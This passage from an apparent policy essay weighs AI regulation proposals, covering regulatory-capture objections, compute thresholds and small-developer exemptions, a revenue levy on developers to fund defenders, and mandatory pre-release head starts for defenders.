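Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company shapes the rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big developers can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would equal 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion but half the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million.

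A law can largely avoid this by exempting smaller developers, so the dispute is partly about where to set the cutoff. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he also thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends a threshold that moves with the frontier, and measures against regulatory capture: a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff for regulators to check companies' claims themselves.

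Exempting small developers leaves a gap in the rules. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Resilience is better suited to covering that gap than rules that a five-person company could not follow.

People who want more regulation have also criticised Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. If Anthropic has too much influence over the rules, legislators can have someone else write them.

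Even if Sacks is right about capture, his objection only gives a reason to fear badly written rules. It doesn't show that defences will be broad enough, quick enough or well enough funded to replace rules. Sacks put the responsibility on developers. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Saunders reports, Sacks told the leading companies to slow down without asking anyone's permission. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, so this kind of restraint has the same weakness as voluntary spending on defence. The leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by early December VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws or real enforcement.

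### Laws that require or pay for defence

Legislators can use the law to build resilience, so regulating models and relying on corporate generosity are not their only options. Zaremba's own account of electricity includes both the safety codes and public investment, which brought power to places the market had not served.

The simplest method is to put a duty on whoever can stop an attack most cheaply. For example, requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders protects everyone at a modest cost to each supplier. This method works badly for a poor water utility. If a law orders it to replace its controllers but provides no money, the utility will have to raise its prices, cut other work or break the law.

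Government could instead add public money to what companies give. In the spending model, a company that captures a share s of the benefit and pays a share c of each dollar spends (s/c)² of the ideal amount. A company that captures 10% of the benefit would therefore spend the ideal amount only if it paid 10 cents of each dollar and taxpayers paid the other 90, which would make the program mainly public spending.

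A levy would raise more from the developers. If it were set at 0.5% of revenue, OpenAI alone would pay about $250 million a year at its recent revenue rate. If developers had to pay in cash, the money could be used to hire maintainers and buy equipment. An independent body would have to decide how to spend the money, since developers would otherwise have an incentive to steer it towards customers for their own products.

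A levy is binding on developers, but it isn't an upstream rule, because it places no conditions on a model before or at release. Someone could therefore support a levy and still oppose mandatory testing. The levy would fix the funding problem but would not give defenders more time.

A law could provide some of that time by requiring developers to give defenders a fixed period before release with any model that proves unusually good at attacks. This would make Glasswing's voluntary head start mandatory. The length would be hard to set. Thirty days might help Microsoft, but a hospital would need much longer, and a long delay would be less useful if an open model of similar ability came out in the meantime.

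The rules could also loosen as protection improves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that the acceptable risk from an open model should depend on how much harm the society receiving it can absorb. A model might be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in three years, once utilities have separated their networks and hospitals have stocked respirators. Regulators would need evidence that those defences were in place, and a developer that wanted to release its model would have a good reason to help pay for them.

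American law can't impose a levy or a waiting period on a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. But defences bought with a levy on American companies would still protect people against attackers who use the foreign model.
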